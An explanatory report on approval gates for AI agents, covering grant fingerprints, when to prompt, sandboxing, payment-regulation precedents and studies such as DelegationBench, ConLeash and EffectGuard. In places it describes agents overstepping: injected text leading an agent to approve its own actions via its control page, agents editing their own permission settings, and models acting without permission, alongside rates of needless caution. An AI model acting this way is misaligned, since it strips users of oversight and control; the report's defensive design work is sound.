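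Grants are hard to protect without a sandbox. OpenClaw keeps its approval policy in a database, by default on the machine where the commands run, and treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator. A command that runs with the user's full file permissions may be able to alter that database. A sandbox can put the grants out of the agent's reach. In NemoClaw, the operator approves destinations from the host machine, outside the sandbox that contains the agent.

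If a boundary fails and the gate fails with it, the gate's failure adds fairly little to the loss, because at the measured value of *c* the gate would have stopped at most 13.6% of what got through. It is more serious when a careless approval or a broad grant also opens the sandbox, because a mistake in the weaker layer then removes the layer that provided most of the protection.

### What the gate does and does not protect against

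| Situation | Example | Effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of action, caused by error | The agent mistakes a live database for a test copy | The user gets a chance to refuse |
| A new kind of action, caused by injection | A web page makes the agent write to an unfamiliar address | The user gets a chance to refuse |
| A new kind of action, caused by misplaced authority | The agent tries to hand out an administrator's role | The user gets a chance to refuse |
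| Harm under an existing grant | The agent sends Dana a confidential file | None, if the fingerprint ignores attachments |
| A harmful first action that the user approves | The user allows a deletion without reading the prompt | None, and a lasting grant allows repeats |
| An action that never reaches the gate | The agent acts through a tool that the gate does not check | None |

Harm under an existing grant is more likely when the grant is broad. When an OpenClaw user permanently approves an MCP tool for Codex, the grant is limited to one agent and one tool on one server, but it allows any arguments. If the tool publishes web pages, a user who approved it to publish meeting notes has also approved it to publish customer records.

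Users can easily overlook actions that never reach the gate, because they see no sign of them. OpenClaw's command approvals apply only to commands on the host machine. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with access to the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and across different chat services. Setting commands to "ask" does not make the agent prompt the user before it writes to a new group, though a user might reasonably expect it to. OpenClaw has separate restrictions for messaging.

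Designers sometimes exempt actions from review on purpose. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without sending the edits to the automated reviewer. Anthropic explains that developers can inspect these edits later through version control, and that reviewing each one would slow down routine work. This reasoning holds for source code under version control, but not for a folder of documents with no saved history.

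### Should better containment replace the prompts?

Some developers regard frequent prompts as a burden and would rather improve the boundary. Anthropic presents its sandbox partly as a way to reduce prompts. The user decides once which files and domains commands may touch, and most commands then run without interruption. Many users seem tired of being asked. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A prompt that almost everyone accepts takes time and may teach people to accept the next one too. The low values of *q* × *c* also support improving the boundary, since narrowing a sandbox or credential could prevent far more harm than adding another prompt.

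One argument for approval prompts is that nobody can draw the boundary finely enough in advance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. If an agent needs an unexpected server halfway through a task, either the network was already wide open or someone must decide then whether to allow the connection. Prompts let the user start with a tight boundary and loosen it only when there is a reason. Anthropic also calls permissions and sandboxing complementary layers, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

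An automated reviewer can answer many of the approval prompts in the user's place, and Anthropic now makes this the default for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Containment is still necessary. Anthropic describes the reviewer as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and says a boundary still adds defence in depth when an agent runs unattended.

The case for replacing prompts is strongest where the boundary already limits the harm. If an agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox with no network, and the developer can restore any file from version control, a prompt adds very little. The case is much weaker for email, because an agent limited to internal addresses can still send a confidential file to the wrong colleague. The user could list every acceptable recipient beforehand, but they would be making the same decisions earlier, with less information about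 each message.

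## Choosing which actions need a grant

A first-time-action gate prompts the user when an action is new, but many new actions are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Suppose an agent runs errands for a small office. If the gate covers every tool call, the user has to approve a weather lookup the first time the agent uses a particular website. Later, the agent pays a supplier's $10,000 invoice under a grant the user gave months ago, then loses track of the payment and pays the invoice again. The gate doesn't prompt the user about the second payment because the recipient and amount match the grant.

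A more detailed fingerprint might not catch the duplicate payment, because the two tool calls can be identical. The agent should instead ask before every large payment, whatever the user has approved before, and never before checking the weather. To sort actions this way, a designer needs criteria besides novelty.

### Reasons to ask besides novelty

An action is more dangerous if nobody can undo it. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify from the same request. A developer who lets the agent move files to the Trash but not delete them permanently can often omit the approval prompt, since the user can restore a file in a few clicks.

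Actions that affect other people are often also hard to undo. The user can't take back a message that a colleague has already read, and a client who changed travel plans because of a wrong calendar entry may already have paid for the ticket. These people never agreed to rely on the agent, and they don't see its approval prompts. The designer should consider their losses even if the user would not be affected.

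The possible loss is easier to measure when an action spends money, so a designer can require the agent to ask before any payment above a set limit, such as $50. The limit should apply to everything the agent commits the user to pay. Otherwise, the agent could sign up without asking for a free trial that turns into an expensive yearly subscription.

Sensitive data is dangerous mainly when it leaves the user's control. An agent that reads a medical letter to find an appointment date has done no harm yet. If it then pastes the letter into a form on an outside website, the user cannot get it back.

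An action may also go beyond what the user requested. In one of Pochampally's test cases, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 p.m. In one version, the user asked for exactly that, while in the other, the user asked the agent only to review tomorrow's calendar and report any conflicts. The proposed tool call is the same in both versions, so a gate would need to compare it with the user's request to tell whether the agent has overstepped.

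### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A simple rule combines these criteria. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted, *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, *c* again the chance that the user refuses such an action when asked, and *a* the cost of interrupting the user. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the user stops a share *c* of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*). The difference is what asking saves, and the prompt is worthwhile if the saving exceeds the cost of the interruption:

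```
ask when p × L × c > a
```

Suppose one in 1,000 of the office agent's payments is unwanted (*p* = 0.001) and an interruption costs 50 cents of the user's time (*a* = $0.50). The value of *c* is 0.136, the refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command. Asking before an unrecoverable $10,000 payment saves $1.36 on average, which is more than the prompt costs. For a $1,000 payment, asking saves about 14 cents, so the prompt isn't worth it. The break-even loss is about $3,700.

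The first time an agent tries a kind of action, *p* is higher because the user hasn't yet confirmed wanting it. Once the user approves, later actions of that kind are less likely to be unwanted. Suppose *p* is 0.01 before the first approval and 0.001 afterwards. With the same *c* and *a*, a prompt is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds about $370 for a new kind of action, or about $3,700 for an approved kind. A gate should therefore never ask about actions with a possible loss below $370, ask only the first time for each kind of action between the two figures, and ask every time above $3,700.

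The exact figures depend on assumed values, but the same reasoning gives a practical way to sort actions:

| When to ask | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | Large payments, permanent deletion of records, sending sensitive data to outsiders, changes to the agent's own permissions | The possible loss is heavy even if the user has approved similar actions |
| The first time | Email to a new colleague, edits to a shared calendar, a small payment to a new supplier | The first answer settles most of the doubt |
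| Never | Looking up the weather, searching a project's files, saving a draft | A mistake usually costs less than the prompt |

Approval lowers *p* for honest mistakes but not for prompt injection aimed at existing grants. A designer who expects such attacks should move more actions into the "every time" group, especially any that could send data out.

### What the rule leaves out

The user may mistakenly refuse an action they wanted. Suppose this happens with one legitimate payment in a hundred, and each mistake costs $100 in late fees and wasted time. That adds about $1 to the average cost of a prompt. Asking about a $10,000 payment still saves $1.36 but now costs $1.50, so it no longer passes the test.

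The rule also treats each prompt separately, although the user's attention is limited. If a prompt about a draft makes the user read the next one less carefully, it lowers *c* for a later payment. A designer could add this harm to *a*, but would have to guess its size. The guess matters most for marginal prompts, which save little on their own and may weaken the important ones.

Some decisions belong to the user even if the agent would make them correctly. An agent that declines a wedding invitation for the user may risk no money and may have guessed the user's wishes perfectly, but many people would still want to make that decision themselves. The same is true of donating to a political party or telling a relative about an illness. Calculating expected loss doesn't capture these cases well, because the user objects to someone else having decided.

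### What people want to decide about their data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide which personal data an AI assistant may share. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests for the assistant, along with the data it proposed to share with a tool to carry them out. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. Either "this time" answer meant that the assistant should ask again next time.

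How often participants chose "always share" depended heavily on the subject of the request. On average, they chose it for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests but only 22.2% in finance requests. Their choices also varied within a subject. For travel, they chose "always share" for 43.9% of the data in calendar requests but 17.8% in cloud-storage requests, where the assistant asked for documents such as passport scans. A single grant for "travel" would have covered both kinds of request without distinguishing between them.

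Across all subjects, permanent answers of either kind made up about 45% of the total, so participants wanted the assistant to check again in more than half of cases. A gate that always remembers the first answer would not do this. However, the assistant was imaginary, and participants never had to respond to the resulting prompts. Wu and colleagues had also primed them to think about privacy.

In a quarter of the requests, the assistant proposed to share something the tool did not need. In these requests, 78.8% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0% in requests without such mistakes. The proportion who chose "always share" at least once was 74.4% in requests with mistakes and 82.8% in those without, though part of that difference may reflect the smaller number of requests with mistakes. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's errors make people less willing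 to give it permissions. A gate could therefore offer to review existing grants after the agent makes a serious mistake.

The participants often shared data that a tool did not need. They did so about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the tool needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they knew it didn't. They were more careful with highly sensitive data, and often withheld passport details and Social Security numbers that the tool did need.

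### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could predict these decisions and so reduce the number of prompts. A language model receives a description of the user and a list of their earlier decisions. A separate program finds participants who made similar choices and passes its most confident recommendations to the model. The model then predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score.

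The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the requests where its confidence was high, but these were only 25.9% of the total. With a gate that acted only on those predictions, the user would still have to answer the other three-quarters of requests.

Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the program's predictions were 66.9% accurate. Always predicting "share" would have been slightly more accurate, because participants had agreed to share in 69.3% of the decisions in the test data. Accuracy rose to 77.7% when the program had the user's decisions from one to four earlier requests, so it needs at least a few answers from the user before it is much use.

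The errors matter more than one would expect from the average. The program would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that participants had permanently refused. It was also weak on some of the most sensitive data, with an accuracy of 59.1% for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. In most of its errors on payment details, it predicted a refusal when the participant would have shared them. Wu and colleagues suggest not making predictions for types of data on which people differ widely, such as account credentials and driver's licence numbers. People largely agree about sharing their music history.

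Two features of the test limit its use for designing a gate. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers, so it did not learn to recognise when someone wants the assistant to ask again. They also counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's choice, even if the participant chose to share something unnecessary. A program that imitates its user perfectly would therefore repeat the user's oversharing, without showing a prompt that might make them reconsider.

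### Letting a model decide when to ask

A model can also judge the action itself instead of predicting the user's answer. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The program always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. A click might open a menu or place an order, so a separate model examines each click and decides whether to ask the user.

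Twelve people tried the prototype in a study that included ordering a pizza. Six thought adding an item to the cart was too low-risk to need approval. Several wanted the agent to ask before making payments, and individual participants also mentioned sending emails and subscribing to services. These preferences fit the rule, since a user can easily empty a cart but may struggle to recover a payment. The study was too small to show how common they are.

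Pochampally tested whether models can make this kind of judgement. DelegationBench contains 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses one of four responses:

- Act, if it has enough permission and information.
- Ask for authorisation, if the action is clear but the user should approve it first.
- Request information, if the model lacks a necessary fact.
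- Refuse, if the action is wrong for some other reason, for example because it is harmful.

A prompt should work differently depending on whether the agent needs authorisation or information. An agent that is about to delete a file permanently needs a yes or a no. An agent that finds two files called "final report" needs to know which one the user means. In a follow-up test, Pochampally answered the models' questions with the same approval each time. The models then carried out the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only a third of questions about timing. An approval screen that offers only "allow" and "deny" therefore cannot replace a way to ask the user questions.

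Of the 156 scenarios, 96 form matched pairs meant to differ in only one respect. Twelve pairs vary each of four factors: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether other people will see the result. The other 60 scenarios include checks such as missing facts, paraphrases, and harmless actions with alarming names. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and at least two agreed on the label for 149.

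Each of ten models judged every scenario five times. The table shows how often they agreed with the students' majority answer and how often they made each of two errors.

| Model | Agreement | Acted when the students would not | Did not act when the students would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
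| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed mainly in how often they wrongly acted without permission, with rates from 20% to 59%. Their rates of needless caution were more similar, between 19% and 29%. The students are an imperfect standard because there were only three of them and they often disagreed. Pochampally found that each student agreed with the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, and the best model's score was close to that range.

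Agreeing often with the students doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for certain risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs.

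The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action, choosing to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, most of the students would still have let the agent act. Irreversibility and higher stakes had smaller effects that varied from model to model, and it made almost no difference whether other people would see the result. Some of these figures are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility differed in more than one respect.

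The models also asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging scenarios. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and an option to question the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for authorisation in 47.5% of its judgements on these scenarios, but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The rate fell for all ten models, though only from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, such as not showing the model a proposed action. A developer who relies on a model to ask should therefore test it while it uses tools.

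Models did much better when they had written rules to follow. Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, and their accuracy ranged from 97% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. This favours deciding in advance which actions need approval, and using a model only for cases the written rules leave open. The model can then add prompts, but it should not be able to remove those the rules require. Magentic-UI works this way for actions its developers have labelled always irreversible, where the model does not decide whether to ask.

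### Fixed tiers in working systems

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents that divides tools according to where they act. Internal tools, such as those for searching the agent's memory or passing a task to another agent, run without approval. External tools, including file operations and any MCP tools the user has installed, need approval for every call by default. The framework also lets the agent pause to ask the user for missing information, separately from its requests for permission.

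This division is easy to apply, but a tool's location is only a rough guide to its risk. A harmless file search counts as external, so the user has to approve it every time. One of the built-in tools that need no approval sends outbound messages. Zhu and colleagues justify the exemption by saying that internal tools cannot affect outside systems, but that is wrong if the tool can message anyone other than the user. Classifying tools by their possible effects would avoid both problems.

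PegasusAI Studio comes closer to doing this. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe it as a web platform where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations, called workflows, on shared computers. Its default settings treat actions as follows:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading logs, checking progress or searching documentation | Never |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data folders | Never |
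| Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder | Every time |
| Submitting a workflow to run | Every time |

Submitting a workflow needs approval even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. The workflow may occupy many machines that other researchers also need, and the user's approval of one workflow is little evidence that they would approve the next. These four rules apply whether or not the action is new.

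Writes outside the project folders need approval because the home folder contains the agent's own configuration and a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. According to Thareja and colleagues, editing either could change the agent's permissions. Such an edit might do no immediate damage, but it could remove the prompts that would have stopped later actions, so the designer should count the losses from those actions in *L*. Mozannar and colleagues found a similar danger when they tested Magentic-UI with its protections deliberately switched off. Injected text led the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions.

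Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. At "approve", the default, it acts under the rules in the table, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. They have not moved any kind of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that the agent can perform it reliably without human correction. To collect that evidence, the platform records what happens after a workflow fails, including whether the user asked the agent for help and whether the next run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. When Thareja and colleagues published, they had no such feedback to evaluate, and most of the platform's users were still its developers and their collaborators.

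## What the fingerprint should cover

In the six-action example, the gate used the tool and recipient as the fingerprint. The table compares that result with the results from three other fingerprints. As before, the user approves every prompt and the gate stores each approval. The two plain emails to Ana have different text.

| Action | Tool only | Tool and recipient | Tool, recipient and whether there is an attachment | All arguments |
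|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email Ana | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 2. Email Ana again | Silent | Silent | Silent | Asks |
| 3. Email Ben with the budget attached | Silent | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 4. Delete a draft | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 5. Email Ana with the budget attached | Silent | Silent | Asks | Asks |
| 6. Email an outside list with the payroll attached | Silent | Asks | Asks | Asks |
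| Total prompts | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the fingerprint contains only the tool's name, the user's approval of a short note to Ana also lets the agent send the payroll file to an outside list. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, raises the same objection to approving a whole class of tools. Such an approval isn't tied to the arguments in a tool call, so the software can reuse approval of a search as approval of a transfer.

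If the fingerprint covers all the arguments, the gate asks before sending the payroll email, but it also asks before sending a second harmless note to Ana. A broader fingerprint, which ignores more details, generally makes the gate ask less often, but more actions that differ from the approved one then run without the user being asked.

Adding some details to the fingerprint produces far more prompts than adding others. Suppose an agent sends 200 different emails to 25 people in a month. Ten of them receive emails both with and without attachments, and the rest receive only emails without attachments. The user would see one prompt if the fingerprint covers only the tool, 25 if it also covers the recipient, 35 if it adds whether there is an attachment, and 200 if it includes every argument. If the grants are permanent and the agent emails the same people in the same pattern next month, only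 the fingerprint with every argument would produce more prompts, another 200.

A detail belongs in the fingerprint if changing it could change the user's answer. The recipient clearly qualifies, and the subject line usually doesn't. The attachment is worth including, but the fingerprint should record more than whether the email has one. Otherwise, after action 5, the gate would also let the agent send Ana the payroll file without asking.

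The message text is a difficult case because including it in the fingerprint means prompting the user for every email, while leaving it out would let the agent paste in a salary without a new prompt.

### Different rules for different tools

A gate can use a detailed fingerprint for some tools and a broad one for others. GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* describes a plan to do this for Duo, the company's coding assistant. Approval of a safe tool, such as one that searches or reads files, would cover all its uses. Approval of a dangerous tool, such as one that runs commands or deletes files, would cover only the exact arguments approved. If the user approved "npm install", which installs the packages a project needs, Duo could repeat that command without asking but would have to ask before running any other.

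This works well for a coding agent that spends much of its time searching files. It helps the office agent less, because sending email would presumably count as dangerous and the user would again get one prompt per email.

GitLab's first version was stricter than the mixed rule. According to GitLab's *[DAP] Enable tool approval with wildcard/pattern approvals*, it required an exact match for every tool, which GitLab considered correct for dangerous tools but tedious in everyday work. GitLab then added an option to approve all uses of a tool for the session. GitLab's *[DAP][Approvals] Allow monolith to handle pattern based approvals* also proposed patterns, so that a user could approve every command beginning with "git checkout". Developers use that command to switch between versions of their code, but some forms of it discard edits not yet saved to the project's history. A user who approves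 the pattern with only switching in mind also allows the agent to discard those edits.

Exceptions can narrow a broad approval. The design in GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* has three levels: allow, ask and deny. A user could allow npm commands but still require a prompt before the agent publishes a package.

The mixed rule also depends on which tools count as safe. By default, GitLab's administrator feature *Agent tool governance* lets tools that only retrieve or display information run without a prompt, but requires approval for tools that write or delete. However, a tool that reads source code can usually also read a file of passwords, and a rule about the reading tool alone cannot account for what the agent does with the passwords next.

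### The precedent in payments

European banks must use strong customer authentication for many online payments. This requires at least two kinds of proof, such as something the customer knows and something the customer has. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires the provider to show the customer the amount and the payee. The resulting code is tied to both, so the customer's approval no longer applies if either one changes.

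This is a one-time approval whose fingerprint is the payee and the amount. The provider may accept each code only once, so the office agent would need a new code to pay a $10,000 invoice a second time, even though the payee and amount are the same.

The regulation also lets providers skip authentication in some cases, and three of these exemptions resemble lasting grants:

| Exemption | What the customer authenticates | What can follow without authentication |
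|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees (Article 13) | Adding the payee to a list | Payments to that payee |
| Recurring payments (Article 14) | The first payment in a series | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee |
| Small online payments (Article 16) | An earlier payment or login | Payments of up to €30 each, within a limit of either €100 in total or five in a row |

The European Commission reasons that recurring payments to a payee the customer has already confirmed are low-risk. Providers may still ask for authentication in all three cases, and they must monitor payments for signs of fraud.

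The limits on small payments show that a fingerprint alone cannot control total spending. It compares one action with one grant, so a hundred payments of €25 would all look equally harmless. A gate for an agent that spends money therefore also needs to keep a running total. A user could then approve, for example, up to $200 a month in payments to a stationery supplier.

The rule on trusted payees is harder to carry over to agents. Article 13 sets no limit on the amount, but it assumes that the customer starts each payment. A customer who puts the electricity company on the list still decides when to pay and how much. If an agent starts the payments, the customer no longer makes those decisions, so a grant to pay a trusted supplier should also limit the amount.

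These rules will stay relevant for some time. The EU is replacing the directive that the regulation supplements, but most of the new package will not apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

### Grants that cover a range of actions

The fingerprints in the first table require a new action to match an old one exactly on the chosen details. A gate can instead check whether the new action falls within the limits of an existing grant. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that does this for MCP tools. It intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

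Some products limit a permanent approval to one project, but Li and colleagues point out that this only determines when the approval applies. If a user permanently approves a search tool while working in the sales project, the tool can still search the whole home folder.

ConLeash describes each call with four components:

- The input location is where the data comes from, such as one file, a folder, the whole computer or the internet.
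- The output location is where the data goes. If the agent reads a file, the output location is the agent's own context.
- The sensitivity label records whether the data is sensitive.
- The effects are what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.

A grant has the same four components, and each one sets a limit. A single file lies within its folder, and the folder lies within the whole computer. For sensitivity and effects, everything in the call must also appear in the grant, so a grant to read and write covers a call that only reads. Writing ⊑ for "lies within", the full condition is:

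```
call ⊑ grant   when   input(call)       ⊑ input(grant)
               and    output(call)      ⊑ output(grant)
               and    sensitivity(call) ⊑ sensitivity(grant)
               and    effects(call)     ⊑ effects(grant)
```

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in a project folder. The agent then tries to read two files there, one containing source code and the other passwords.

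| Component | Grant | Read the source code | Read the passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input location | The project folder | One file in the folder: within | One file in the folder: within |
| Output location | The agent's context | The agent's context: within | The agent's context: within |
| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Not sensitive: within | Sensitive: outside |
| Effects | Read | Read: within | Read: within |
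| Result | | Allow | Ask |

One component of the password file's fingerprint doesn't match, which is enough to trigger a prompt. A fingerprint made of only the tool and folder would have treated the two files as the same.

These general categories cannot distinguish one folder from another, or Dana's address from Lee's, so ConLeash also lets a grant specify a particular file, folder or recipient. The order of the categories is partly a matter of judgement. ConLeash treats the internal network as part of the public internet, so a grant to send data to the internet also covers internal services, but some offices would want the reverse order.

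When several rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the most specific one. If the most specific rules disagree, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user. The user can also state a prohibition in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash turns this into a rule that no grant can override.

### Choosing a wider or narrower grant

ConLeash's prompts let the user choose how broad a permission to grant. If the agent wants to read one file in a project's library folder, the user can allow that file, everything in the library folder, or all the source code. For an email with an attachment, the user can choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. Each choice widens one component without loosening the limits on the others.

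Li and colleagues considered having the software widen grants automatically, by finding the smallest set of rules that would reproduce all the user's past decisions. Approvals for two files in the same folder would then become one approval for the whole folder. ConLeash instead lets the user choose from a short list of options. That seems wise, since someone who has approved two files may know of a third in the same folder that the agent shouldn't read.

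Suppose the office agent's user has marked the payroll folder as sensitive. They approve plain emails to Ana at action 1, so action 2 needs no prompt. At action 3, they allow the agent to send non-sensitive files from the budget folder to anyone at the company. The deletion at action 4 needs its own approval, but action 5 needs no prompt because Ana works at the company and the budget is not sensitive. No earlier approval covers the payroll email at action 6, so ConLeash prompts the user.

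The user sees four prompts, as many as with the tool-and-recipient fingerprint, but this time the user has explicitly agreed to let Ana have the budget. If the agent later tried to send her the payroll, ConLeash would prompt the user about that too.

### Harm assembled from granted steps

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions even if the user has granted each one. Suppose the user has allowed the office agent to read the payroll file, save any data in the project folder, and email non-sensitive project files to an outside accountant. The agent reads the payroll file, saves a summary of everyone's salary in the project folder, and emails the summary to the accountant. A gate that checks only the tool, folder and recipient allows each step because it matches an existing grant.

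ConLeash catches this by making the sensitivity label follow the data. It updates its labels after each call, using three rules:

- When a call reads or writes data, the destination takes on the data's label and keeps any label it already has.
- When a call runs a program, the destination becomes sensitive whatever the program was meant to do, because ConLeash cannot tell what it did.
- When a call deletes something, ConLeash stops tracking it.

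The payroll file is sensitive, so the agent's context becomes sensitive when it reads the file, and so does the summary when the agent saves it. The email to the accountant then falls outside a grant for non-sensitive files. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent compresses a private file before emailing it. The archive keeps the file's sensitivity label despite its new name and format.

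Text that the model writes is harder to label. Once the agent has read a sensitive file, anything it writes afterwards might contain something from that file. If all that text inherits the file's label, the user will be prompted to approve many harmless emails later in the session. Li and colleagues count data from text typed directly into a call as non-sensitive, which would avoid those prompts. But the agent could then type a salary into an email, and the salary might not keep its label.

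### How well ConLeash works

ConLeash's check is deterministic, so the same labels and grants always produce the same decision. The labels come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reads the tool's description and the call's arguments and proposes a value for each component. Other software rejects values that are not on the permitted list. If tracking the data gives a stricter sensitivity label than the model did, ConLeash uses the stricter one.

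A wrong label can still defeat the gate. If the model classifies a confidential contract as non-sensitive and nothing else marks it, the software will find, based on that label, that the grant covers the email, and it won't prompt the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the labelled description of a call, which may differ from what the call does. Labelling by the model also causes nearly all of the delay, taking 4.69 seconds per call compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the check. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing labels in advance would remove most of the wait.

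To test ConLeash, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 *traces*, or sequences of 2 to 19 tool calls. They had a language model write the traces from the tool descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, then reviewed the results by hand. In 203 traces, every call stays within what the user has allowed. In 640, a later call goes beyond an earlier grant, and in 141, a call breaks one of the user's prohibitions.

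ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond a grant and blocked 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. The missed calls broke rules that its policy language could not express, such as a ban on inviting outsiders to a calendar event. In traces that used several servers, ConLeash got every step right only 82.6% of the time. The model sometimes gave a call a stricter label than it had given a similar call earlier, which caused needless prompts.

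These results are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues produced the benchmark's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The benchmark therefore shows that the model usually assigns the intended labels. It cannot show that the four components capture what users care about, because a harm the components miss would not count as an error.

Li and colleagues also collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, containing 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%). In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. Permanent approval of a tool or server detected none of the 291, since it never asks again. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, but it is meant to catch only actions that are dangerous in themselves.

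The real sessions are better evidence than the benchmark because the agents were doing actual work. However, Li and colleagues labelled the crossings by their own definition, and many of those calls may have been what the developer wanted. The 278 detections would mean more than five prompts per session. The comparison also doesn't count needless prompts, so it doesn't show how many a developer would have to put up with to catch the deleted folder.

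Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. With ConLeash, existing approvals let 41.9% of tool calls go ahead without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In a separate part of the study, the participants wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three included vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

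The study suggests that people will give lasting permission more readily when they can limit it. Li and colleagues argue that the limits also make people safer, because ConLeash asks again when an agent exceeds them. But they do not report how often participants refused the harmful calls when asked.

A gate could avoid relying on a model's labels if developers described their tools in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) presents a test environment in which every tool declares its effect and the records it reads or changes. A tool that updates one calendar event declares that event, while a tool that searches the calendar declares all of them. If an argument isn't yet available, the software treats the call as one that could affect any matching record. Each tool also declares whether repeating a call would change anything further, so the software can detect a repeated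 payment. These declarations stay the same between calls, but they depend on the developer getting them right and do not identify which records are confidential.

### When an approved call has a new effect

A fingerprint that covers every argument can still allow an action the user never agreed to. Suppose the office agent asks to send a report to the "project team" mailing list, and the user approves because all 12 members are colleagues. Before the message goes out, someone adds a client to the list. The tool call is identical to the one the user approved, but the client now receives the report.

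*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this problem *stale consent*. The mailing list is an example of one cause, a name that stands for a changing group. The paper identifies several others, which might affect the office agent as follows:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The software runs a search again | "Delete all drafts about the merger" now finds a draft the user wrote this morning |
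| The software fills in a missing argument | A calendar tool invites the whole department unless the agent names the guests |
| A reference points to something new | "Latest report" now means the confidential version |
| The surrounding data changes | A full refund is larger because the customer has placed another order |

GitLab's example has the same weakness. An exact match for "npm install" checks only the text of the command, but the packages it installs can change if someone edits the project's package list.

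The paper's solution is EffectGuard, a program that wraps around the agent's tools and handles a risky action in three steps. It first does a *dry run* to work out what the action would do without doing it. The user then approves that result, called the resolved effect. Just before executing the action, EffectGuard works out the effect again and checks that it still lies within what the user approved.

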